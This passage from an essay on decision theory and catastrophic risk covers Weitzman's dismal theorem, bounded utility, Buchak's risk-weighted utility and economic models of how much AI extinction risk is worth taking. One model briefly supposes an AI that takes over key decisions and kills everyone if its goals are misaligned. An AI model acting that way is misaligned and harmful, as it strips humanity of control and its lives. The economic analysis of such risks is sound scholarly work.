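With curvature 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. The probability also falls at each step, but by a smaller and smaller proportion. If it falls with the tenth power of the number of steps, going from the hundredth step to the hundred-and-first reduces it by only about 10%. The value of an extra unit eventually grows faster than the probability falls, so the price is infinite. More data make the probability fall faster, but no finite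 amount makes it fall fast enough to make the price finite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and proved it for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

The theorem concerns the slope of the utility function, so a floor on utility alone does not prevent the infinite price. For example, the square root of consumption has a floor of 0 but is infinitely steep there. Expected utility behaves differently from the price in the Student-t example. It is minus infinity if curvature is above 1 and finite if utility is logarithmic. If curvature is below 1, it is plus infinity, because extraordinary wealth is also much more likely than under a normal distribution.

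To obtain a finite price, Weitzman assumed that the agent dies if consumption falls below some minimum. He derived the minimum from λ, the rate at which she would trade consumption against a small risk of death. For individuals, λ is very roughly estimated at 100 times annual consumption, and he presumed it would be much higher for civilisation. With curvature 2, her utility is λ + 1 − 1/*C* if she lives and 0 if she dies.

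If λ is 1,000, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe lowers her expected utility by 5, the same loss as cutting her consumption to a sixth. She would therefore give up as much as 83% of her consumption to avoid it. The same calculation gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. A floor makes the infinite price finite, but the price then depends heavily on where one puts the floor. Weitzman acknowledged this and said that removing the infinity does not remove the underlying problem.

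### Replies to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus replied that a fat-tailed distribution does not by itself make expected utility infinite. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to some power of consumption, and expected utility is finite if curvature is less than that power plus two. It is finite with a power of 1.5 and a curvature of 2.5, but minus infinity with a power of 1 and a curvature of 3.5. Weitzman's tail is fatter than any of these power-law tails because he applied the Student-t distribution to the logarithm of consumption. Nordhaus also pointed out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, the possibility of such a catastrophe would give no reason to choose one policy over another.

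Millner (2013) reviewed the wider debate in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. Some critics had argued that an infinite price for the first unit of future consumption shows only that we should save something. They said the price falls as we save more, so the best amount to save is still finite. Millner replied that this assumes we can deliver some consumption to the future with certainty, which may be impossible if a climate catastrophe could happen under any policy. In his example, damage grows with the square of warming, and the probability density of extreme warming falls with the inverse square of warming. If no policy can make that density fall faster, expected utility is minus infinity under every policy for any curvature above 1.5.

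Millner found objections to the utility function more convincing. He showed that a more general family of functions gives finite answers even with fat tails, and concluded that the main question is how bad a society should consider a catastrophe to be. Asking its members may not settle this, because he proved that social welfare can have no floor even if every individual's utility function is bounded. A tiny minority with extreme risk aversion can dominate the total. If one person in a million considered extinction ten billion times as bad as everyone else did, the average badness would be about 10,000 times higher than if that person agreed with the rest.

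In a follow-up article, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. That seems reasonable, because the infinity depends on a utility function that few people would defend near zero, but replacing that function doesn't remove the sensitivity to λ.

### Long horizons

Unlikely events can also dominate expected utility without fat tails. Eden and colleagues study an agent who chooses an investment strategy once and then lets her wealth compound for a very long time. As the horizon lengthens, the probability of an unusual proportion of bad years shrinks exponentially, but the utility at stake in that case can grow exponentially.

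They prove that with constant relative risk aversion, one proportion of good and bad years, *q*, ends up deciding the choice. Let *g*(*q*) be the growth rate of wealth if that proportion occurs, and *I*(*q*) the rate at which its probability shrinks over time. An agent with curvature *k* then values a strategy at

- the highest value of *g*(*q*) − *I*(*q*)/(1 − *k*), if *k* is below 1
- the lowest value of *g*(*q*) + *I*(*q*)/(*k* − 1), if *k* is above 1

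Unlikely riches determine the choice when curvature *k* is below 1, because utility is then bounded only below, while unlikely ruin determines it when *k* is above 1 and utility is bounded only above. As *k* approaches 1, the penalty on unlikely proportions of outcomes grows without limit, so only the typical proportion matters, as in Kelly betting. Logarithmic utility (*k* = 1) has neither bound, but when wealth compounds, its logarithm changes only in proportion to time, too slowly to offset exponentially shrinking probabilities.

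When the coin lands heads 60% of the time, an agent with utility −1/*w* bets like a Kelly bettor who expects 55% heads, and an agent with square-root utility bets like one who expects 69%. In 1,000 tosses, the chance of 55% heads or fewer is below one in a thousand, and the chance of 69% or more is about one in a billion.

Eden and colleagues use *u*(*w*) = *w* − 1/*w*, which is unbounded above and below, to study hope and fear together. An agent with this utility function is almost risk-neutral when rich and extremely averse to ruin when poor. She divides her money between cash, which loses 3% a year, and a stock that gains 10% in 95% of years and loses 80% in the other 5%. Her expected utility is her average wealth minus the average of 1/wealth, so over a long horizon, whichever average grows faster determines her choice.

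| Share in stock | Yearly growth of average wealth | Yearly growth of average 1/wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
| 87% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 51% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

With everything in the stock, her wealth would typically grow by about 1% a year and would almost never dwindle to nothing over a long horizon. But the second average would grow faster, so fear of ruin determines her choice. She puts 87% in the stock, the largest share at which the second average doesn't grow faster. Eden and colleagues express the loss as a fall in her equivalent guaranteed growth rate from 0.054 to 0.043. She holds back because of histories in which about 16% of years are bad. The chance of that many bad years is roughly 1 in 27,000 over a century and smaller over longer periods.

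She can recover the lost growth by dividing her money once, at the start, between an all-stock fund and one that keeps 51% in stock. The first fund makes her average wealth grow by 5.5% a year. The second keeps her from becoming so poor that 1/wealth dominates.

An economist would struggle to infer this agent's utility function from her record. Her wealth would almost certainly have grown, and *w* − 1/*w* is nearly equal to *w* when *w* is large. The economist would conclude that she was risk-neutral and be puzzled that she didn't put everything in stock.

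Unlikely events can still matter when utility is bounded on both sides. Suppose an agent with utility −1/*w* starts with wealth of 1, and every available investment is certain to grow. Her utility stays between −1 and 0, so adding a floor at −1 changes none of her choices, and she still behaves as if bad years were more common than they are. Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over long horizons.

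### The costs of a ceiling

An agent near her ceiling is almost indifferent to enormous gains and losses. With utility *w*/(*w* + 1), 1,000 Earths give her a utility of 0.999, so a million Earths would add only about 0.001. She would rather lose 500 of her 1,000 Earths for certain than take a 0.11% risk of losing them all. If every Earth is equally valuable, the certain loss is about 450 times the expected loss from the risk.

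A ceiling also conflicts with adding up welfare, because the value of saving one world then depends on how many others there are. The agent with one Earth at *w* = 1 needed a 75% chance of winning before she would gamble it on double or nothing. If there are 100 other Earths, too far away for the gamble to affect, she needs only 50.5% and accepts Cowen's odds. A defender of the ceiling can say this is sensible, because losing our Earth would still leave 100 others. That defence is less convincing if *w* includes all past welfare, because her decision then depends partly on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

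The four axioms don't require utility to be proportional to total welfare, so a utilitarian can put a ceiling on utility without violating them. But she would have to accept both of these consequences, which Bankman-Fried's risk neutrality avoids.

### The costs of having no ceiling

An agent with linear utility has no best stopping point in Cowen's game. Planning to stop after eleven rounds is better than planning to stop after ten, and twelve is better still, but never stopping makes destruction certain.

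In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. She receives two Earths if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one Earth to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. An agent with linear utility would give up any number of Earths to play once, even though seven times out of eight she would receive eight or fewer. She would then exchange whatever she won for another turn. This happens even though every prize is finite, whereas Bankman-Fried told Cowen that the mathematics of expected value works well as long as the numbers are finite. Logarithmic utility makes the game's expected utility finite, but prizes that grow fast enough make it infinite again, as they do for any utility function with no upper bound.

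The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that the choice between bounded and unbounded utility is part of a more general dilemma about tiny probabilities. Suppose an agent starts with one Earth for certain, and each step multiplies her chance of getting the prize by 0.99 and makes the prize vastly larger. If each step is an improvement, then by transitivity so are all of them together. After 1,000 steps, she has traded a guaranteed Earth for a 1-in-23,000 chance of something enormous, and further steps make the chance arbitrarily small. To avoid this, she must either give up transitivity or at some point refuse to reduce her chances slightly, however much larger the prize becomes. With the bounded utility function *w*/(*w* + 1) and prizes that grow a millionfold each time, an agent who starts at *w* = 1 takes the first step and refuses the second.

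Many people find both options hard to accept, but someone who cares most about avoiding ruin has reason to prefer the upper bound on utility. The bound may make her pass up gains that she would value highly on reflection, but without it she could accept almost certain destruction for a small chance at a large enough prize.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes replacing expected utility with a weaker requirement, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. In Cowen's game neither option dominates, since accepting gives a chance of two Earths and refusing guarantees one. Tarsney shows that if an agent is uncertain enough about how much value there is elsewhere, many gambles with higher expected value become dominant, but not those that depend on sufficiently small probabilities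 of extreme payoffs. The agent can therefore decline those gambles without putting an upper bound on value. She may still have to accept Cowen's offer, because 51% is not a small probability and enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe could make accepting dominant.

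## Setting the utility of extinction in models of AI risk

Several economists have asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the growth that artificial intelligence (AI) might bring. They maximise expected utility throughout, so their answers depend heavily on the utility function they choose. The best-known models come from the economist Charles Jones. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when we should continue rapid progress in AI and when we should stop. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier version of the same article, gives death a utility of 0 and a year of life with consumption *c* a utility of

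*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵏ/(1 − *k*)

where *k* is the curvature. With curvature 1, the second term is log *c*.

Jones adds the constant *ū* only to the utility of being alive, so it can change choices, whereas a constant added to every utility would not. The size of *ū* determines how much worse death is than a drop in consumption. Without it, a utility function with curvature above 1 would be negative at every level of consumption, and death would be better than any life in the model.

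Jones sets the constant using the amounts that Americans pay for safety. These imply that a life is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is about six times average annual consumption, so if today's consumption is set to 1, life today must have a utility of 6. The constant is then 6 with logarithmic utility, 7 with curvature 2 and 6.5 with curvature 3.

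### A fiftyfold rise in consumption

Suppose AI will either kill everyone immediately or make everyone's consumption 50 times higher forever, and that consumption will otherwise stay as it is. The largest acceptable risk of extinction is

1 − *u*(now)/*u*(after)

With logarithmic utility, *u*(now) is 6 and *u*(after) is 6 + log 50 ≈ 9.9, so the largest acceptable risk is 39%. The table gives the same calculation for other curvatures, and for a year of life worth 20 years' consumption instead of six.

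| Curvature | Utility gained from fiftyfold consumption | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 | Acceptable risk if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.91 | 39% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8% | 2% |

Curvature and the value of life are separate choices, although we can't tell from a single decision which of them makes someone cautious. A person with logarithmic utility who values a year of life at 24 years' consumption accepts a 14% risk, and so does a person with curvature 2 who values it at six years' consumption. But they accept different risks for other prizes. The first would accept a 3% risk to double their consumption, and the second would accept 8%. The first would accept a 37% risk for a millionfold increase, while the second would still accept only 14%, because her utility is bounded above.

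Another way to get from 39% to 16% is to leave the value of life at six and give extinction a utility of −14. This is the jump penalty again, applied only to extinction. It suits someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of everyone's deaths but doesn't think people should spend more on seat belts.

### Jones's results

In Jones's first model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as 1% of the value of life is less than 10% of consumption. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

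With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that society keeps using AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With curvature 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With curvature 3, it stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never start, whichever of the three utility functions it uses. Jones says that both annual risks are made up.

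In the second model, AI poses a one-time risk, and if humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year forever, compared with 2% without AI. In the 2023 version, the largest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with curvature 2 and 1.9% with curvature 3. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarises the 2024 article's findings as 33% with logarithmic utility and 2% or less with curvature 2 or 3.

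The figures for curvature 2 and 3 are well below the 14% and 8% in the table, mainly because people in this model will get richer even without AI. With curvature 2, infinite consumption starting today would justify a 14% risk if consumption would otherwise stay constant. But after discounting, ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that benefit, so the acceptable risk is only 7%. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

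### When AI also lowers mortality

AI might also cure diseases. If it halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risks in the 2023 version would then rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%.

Curvature matters much less here because the main benefit is extra years of life, which don't lose value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of a 1% death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. If consumption stayed constant, that gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, whether a year of life is worth six or sixty years' consumption.

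This result relies on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines when the two differ. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish them, since she has a 10% chance of dying either way. Someone who cares about her descendants does, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

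In one version of their model, a planner cares only about the average welfare of the people alive at each date, so individual mortality drops out of the formula. If such a planner had curvature 2 and discounted the future at 2% a year, halving the death rate would leave the acceptable risk at 4.9%, while in Jones's model it rises to 29%. The two planners value consumption in the same way but disagree about whether longer lives are better when the average year is no better.

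### Growiec and Prettner's four curvatures

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the important decisions. If its goals match human flourishing, the economy grows much faster. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75% a year.

Their utility function is (*C*¹⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − *k*), where *C* is consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum. Utility is 0 both at the minimum and in death. Unlike Jones's function, it has no separate constant for the value of being alive, so changing the curvature also changes how bad death is. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum. We can use this figure to calculate the value of a year of life in their model, and the acceptable risk if a year were instead worth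 six years' consumption, as in Jones's model. The table assumes 30% growth with AI and a 3% discount rate.

| Curvature | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | Any below 100% | Any below 100% |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the results are extremely sensitive to humanity's level of risk aversion. But most of the drop from 45% to 0.28% comes from the value of a year of life, which rises from 11 times annual consumption to 430 times. At average American consumption of $40,000, a year of life is worth about $17 million with a curvature of 1.5 and almost $2 billion with a curvature of 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because it fits most estimates of individual risk aversion, but those estimates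 don't show that a year of life is worth $17 million.

Growiec and Prettner note that using this kind of function means assuming that people's willingness to shift consumption between years also determines humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They call this uncharted territory and advise caution about the results. They include curvatures of 1 and below partly because the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

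They also ask how far away extinction would have to be, if it were certain, for the planner to accept the AI. The minimum is 42 years with logarithmic utility and 196 years with curvature 1.5.

Even the planner with logarithmic utility, who accepts a 45% risk when the alternative is no AI, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. These choices are consistent because, at 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it forever amounts to getting the same growth seven years late.

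### Spending to reduce the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. In a rough calculation that values a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth spending $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

The full model allows for the possibility that spending achieves little. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years, and no amount of spending could reduce this below 0.5%. Spending one year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. With curvature 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

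Jones then varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, with initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, typically because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it.

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier questions whether the $10 million figure applies to extinction, because governments use it for risks such as car accidents, which kill some people while others survive. She looks instead at US spending on defence against asteroids. On a rough estimate, about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the years remaining after a decade. At that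 value, the best level of spending on AI risk in Jones's baseline case would be zero.

But the low spending may not reflect what people value. Chevalier notes that 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey considered asteroid defence a top priority for NASA. The public may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and each country has an incentive to let others pay. Chevalier also mentions that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Asteroid budgets alone can't show which explanation is right, so they are weak evidence for any particular utility of extinction.

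### Counting future generations

The most common objection to these models is that they count only what living people would lose from extinction and leave out everyone who would have lived later. Commenters on LessWrong raised it in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, asking whether digital people count and whether extinction deserves a penalty beyond everyone's utility going to zero.

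The objection applies to the baseline of the spending model, which gives future generations no weight. Jones also calculates a version that gives them a little weight, by including as many future people as are alive today and valuing each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The average across simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%.

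The earlier models include future people, but their number doesn't always matter. In the first model, the number cancels out because each future person would gain from the growth as well as lose from extinction. In the second, welfare is the discounted total for everyone alive at each date, including people born later. The results depend only on the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. A selfish person with a 1% discount rate therefore accepts the same risks as a planner with a 2% discount rate who counts everyone in a population with a 1% birth rate.

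Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones supposes that AI would make consumption infinite immediately. With curvature 2, lowering the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because with the same birth rate and fewer deaths, the population grows faster forever. Longer lives can justify a large risk even without permanent population growth. If the number of births each year is fixed and there is no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, which would justify a 50% risk.

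The size of the future also matters less than whether it depends on AI. Suppose humanity's long-term future is worth another 100 units, on the scale where life today is worth 6. In the fiftyfold example with logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk falls from 39% to 3.6% if humanity can have that future without AI, and rises to 94.5% if it can't. Two people who care equally about future generations can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what humanity could achieve without AI.

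### Disagreements about values and about facts

How bad extinction is, how much to discount future welfare, and whether to care about total or average welfare are questions of value. So is the curvature of utility, if curvature means how much extra consumption matters to someone who already has plenty. Growth, mortality and the probability of extinction are questions of fact, and people with the same utility function can disagree about them.

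*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that growth will be very fast. Tasks that AI can't yet do act as "weak links" that hold back the rest of the economy. These links may also bring the dangers forward, because damaging just one can cause great harm. If growth with AI were 4% a year instead of 10%, the acceptable risk in Jones's second model would fall from 36% to 12.5% with logarithmic utility, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with curvature 2. People whose utility has high curvature therefore have less reason to argue about growth, since even infinite consumption would justify only a 7% risk.

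People who agree on both values and forecasts can also differ on how much AI risk to take, because some are poorer than others. In Jones's first model, with curvature 2 and a 2% annual risk, an American with average consumption should never start the AI, but someone with half that consumption should run it for about five years, at a total risk of 10%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that poor countries may therefore be more willing than rich ones to take the risk.

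It can be impossible to tell from someone's preferred spending whether she disagrees about values or about probabilities. In Jones's spending model, halving the risk of extinction lowers the best spending from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP, and so does halving the value of life, because the best spending depends only on the product of the two. Someone who wants to spend 8.3% might think that extinction is half as likely as Jones assumes, or half as bad. To find out which, we would need separate evidence of the probability she assigns to extinction.

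## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes: risk-weighted expected utility

Two people can agree on how likely extinction is and how bad it would be, and still disagree about whether to risk it. One of them may give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, and the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this can be rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a *risk function* to each agent's utilities and probabilities. This function determines how much a given chance of doing better matters to that agent. The saver could therefore refuse her bet even if every dollar were worth the same to her.

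### Buchak's formula

We can calculate expected utility by starting with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting it. Buchak applies the risk function *r* to those probabilities. If a gamble's outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, its risk-weighted expected utility is

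REU = *u*₁ + *r*(P₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(P₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, P₃ is the probability of getting at least *u*₃, and so on. According to *Buchak on risk and rationality*, *r* must rise continuously from 0, when the probability is 0, to 1, when the probability is 1. If *r*(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25% of it, so the agent is cautious.

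Suppose the saver has this second risk function and her utility equals her wealth. A 60% chance of $200,000, with ruin otherwise, is worth 0.36 × $200,000 = $72,000 to her, so she keeps her $100,000. Another gamble has a 20% chance of ruin, a 50% chance of $100,000 and a 30% chance of $200,000. The 80% chance of at least $100,000 is worth 0.64 × $100,000 = $64,000 to her, and the 30% chance of another $100,000 adds 0.09 × $100,000 = $9,000. The total is $73,000, although the average result is $110,000.

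She would accept double or nothing at a 71% chance of winning, as would a saver with square-root utility and no special attitude to risk. But the two differ on small bets. The square-root saver needs only a 50.01% chance of winning to stake $100 at even money, because her utility function is almost straight over so small a range. The first saver still needs 71%. A utility function with a kink at $100,000, where a lost dollar matters 2.4 times as much as a gained one, would match her choices. But the kink would have to move every time her wealth changed, so this function fails the stability test.

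The economist John Quiggin proposed the formula in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility". Economists now call the approach rank-dependent utility, because an outcome's weight depends on where it ranks among the gamble's possible outcomes. As Quiggin recalls in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the idea in 1992 to repair their account of how people choose. Buchak later defended the formula as an account of how people may rationally choose.

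Quiggin reasoned that someone who repeatedly takes small risks of disaster will very probably suffer one. That is a reason to be cautious, but not a reason to use a risk function in particular, since the saver's exponential utility function limited her lifetime chance of ruin without one.

### How a small chance of ruin counts double

With *r*(p) = p², a 1% chance of ruin gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The weight of any small chance of ruin is about twice its probability, so in simple cases the theory has about the same effect as doubling the penalty for ruin.

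Let ruin have utility 0 and safety utility 1, and suppose a gamble offers a 99% chance of a win and a 1% chance of ruin. An expected utility maximiser gives up safety for this gamble if the win has a utility of at least 1.0101. Lowering the utility of ruin to −1, which doubles the penalty, raises this threshold to 1.0202. Keeping ruin at 0 and using the risk function p² raises the threshold from 1.0101 to 1.0203. An observer could not tell from this choice alone whether the agent considers ruin twice as bad or gives it twice the weight.

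With *r*(p) = p³, a small chance of ruin counts about triple. Buchak thinks there is a limit to how cautious a reasonable person can be. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of a gamble's consequences as about the better half is close to that limit. Among risk functions of the form pᵏ, this corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, so a small chance of ruin would get at most about 2.6 times its usual weight. Changing the utility function can make a far bigger difference. In Growiec and Prettner's model, raising the curvature from 1 to 2 made a year of life more than 4,000 times as valuable in terms of consumption.

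The risk function also cannot represent the view that no gain justifies any chance of ruin, however small. Because *r* is continuous, a small enough chance of ruin is always worth taking for a better prize. The theory therefore keeps continuity and gives up independence, whereas lexical priority for avoiding ruin does the opposite.

### Two choices that no utility function fits

Risk weighting no longer resembles a doubled penalty when ruin is already likely for other reasons. Suppose a win is worth 1.06 and one of three events will happen, with probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%. The table shows two choices, each between a cautious option and a bold one, with the options' scores under *r*(p) = p².

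| Option | 1% event | 49% event | 50% event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, first choice | Safety | Safety | Safety | 1 |
| Bold, first choice | Ruin | Win | Safety | 0.9945 |
| Cautious, second choice | Safety | Safety | Ruin | 0.25 |
| Bold, second choice | Ruin | Win | Ruin | 0.2545 |

The agent is cautious in the first choice and bold in the second. But the two choices differ only in the 50% event, where both options always have the same result. In an expected utility calculation, that event adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. What remains is whether

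0.01*u*(ruin) + 0.49*u*(win)

is greater than 0.50*u*(safety), and the answer must be the same both times. A utility function that makes ruin bad enough for her to refuse the first risk also makes her refuse the second. No utility function over ruin, safety and a win can therefore represent her preferences.

Her preference reverses because the extra 1% chance of ruin lowers the bold option's score by more in the first choice than in the second, while the win adds 0.0144 in both. In the first choice, the extra chance of ruin lowers the score by 0.0199 because it replaces certain safety with a small risk. In the second, she already has a 50% chance of ruin, and one more percentage point lowers the score by only 0.0099. If she already had a 90% chance of ruin, it would lower the score by 0.0019. A fixed penalty can't reproduce this pattern because it subtracts the same amount for every percentage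 point.

This may not be a reasonable way to fear ruin. In both choices, if 10,000 people took the bold option, about 100 would be ruined because of it and about 4,900 would gain. Someone who cares about ruin because of what it does to people has no obvious reason to treat the two choices differently. Buchak (2012) objects in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that expected utility theory doesn't let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. The cautious option's minimum is safety in the first choice and ruin in the second, while the bold option's minimum is ruin in both.

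### The Allais paradox

The Allais paradox has the same structure. In the version Mogensen uses, people tend to prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

The risk function p² produces both preferences if winning nothing has utility 0 and $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. Outside that range, the agent takes the bolder option both times or the more cautious one both times. Buchak's theory therefore rules out some patterns of choice. In the earlier version, with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, an agent whose utility equals her money and whose risk function is p² chooses the $2,400 option both times. With the milder risk function p¹·², she switches, as many people do.

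Buchak also proved that if an agent's preferences obey her axioms, they determine the agent's probabilities and risk function uniquely, and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. So a modeller can't refit the risk function for every new bet. Pettigrew nevertheless argues that expected utility can accommodate these preferences if we describe the outcomes more finely. Buchak denies this in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Other critics argue that people with such preferences run into trouble when they choose in stages.

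### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a risk-averse agent may have reason to hasten human extinction, even though one might expect her to work harder than others to prevent it. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good.

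Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of all other futures grow or shrink in proportion. Utility is total human happiness minus suffering, and one unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The table gives Pettigrew's figures if the donor keeps her money, and the weights that follow from the risk function p¹·⁵.

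| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, so an expected utility maximiser supports the Happy Future Fund. Her donation adds about a billion units of expected utility. The risk function reduces the weight of the best outcome and raises that of the worst, so that the long miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the long happy one. Because the Happy Future Fund makes both futures more likely, supporting it now lowers risk-weighted expected utility by about 9 million units, while supporting the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much.

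The reversal happens at an exponent of about 1.41, so the donor doesn't have to be unusually timid. With an exponent of 1.5, she would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35, even if each new species gave her the same pleasure. Pettigrew reports that with an exponent of 1.5 or more, the reversal holds whatever the present probability of extinction. The reversal is less secure if both charities also spend money on improving the future in case humanity survives. The Happy Future Fund then quickly comes out ahead at an exponent of 1.5, although a more risk-averse donor may still choose the other charity.

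### How the utilities determine the worst outcome

Pettigrew's result requires a possible future that is worse than extinction. If a billion miserable years were no worse than extinction, the Happy Future Fund would move probability from the worst outcomes to better ones, and every donor would prefer it, whatever her risk function. A risk-averse donor gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but her utilities determine which outcomes those are. Two donors with the same aversion to risk can therefore support opposite charities if only one of them thinks extinction is the worst outcome.

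The donor's choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. At an exponent of 1.5, she switches back to the Happy Future Fund if the long miserable future is less than about two-fifths as bad as the long happy one is good, or if the happy future is three times as good as Pettigrew assumes. At 1.6, the happy future would have to be about nine times as good. Pettigrew considers whether art, science and other achievements could add that much value to a happy future, with no matching loss in a miserable one, and accepts that they might.

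An expected utility maximiser could also prefer the Quiet End Foundation if she thought the long miserable future was more than about 100 times as bad as the long happy one is good. For this one decision, a utility function can therefore explain the preference without a risk function. The donor's choice of charity wouldn't show whether she was averse to risk or especially concerned about suffering.

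### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should support the Quiet End Foundation. He starts from Buchak's view that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict and proposes combining the attitudes of everyone affected, giving more weight to the cautious. In his example, a climber leads seven others on a rope and can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. All eight agree on how good the summit would be and how bad a fall would be, but three are cautious enough to want to go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take everyone down. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he concludes that even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose on their behalf as a risk-averse one would.

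Pettigrew stays agnostic about what to conclude from this. In the published version of his paper (2024), he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler principle explains the climbing case, namely that we shouldn't expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent. It also lets a surgeon perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has consented, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient might be very cautious.

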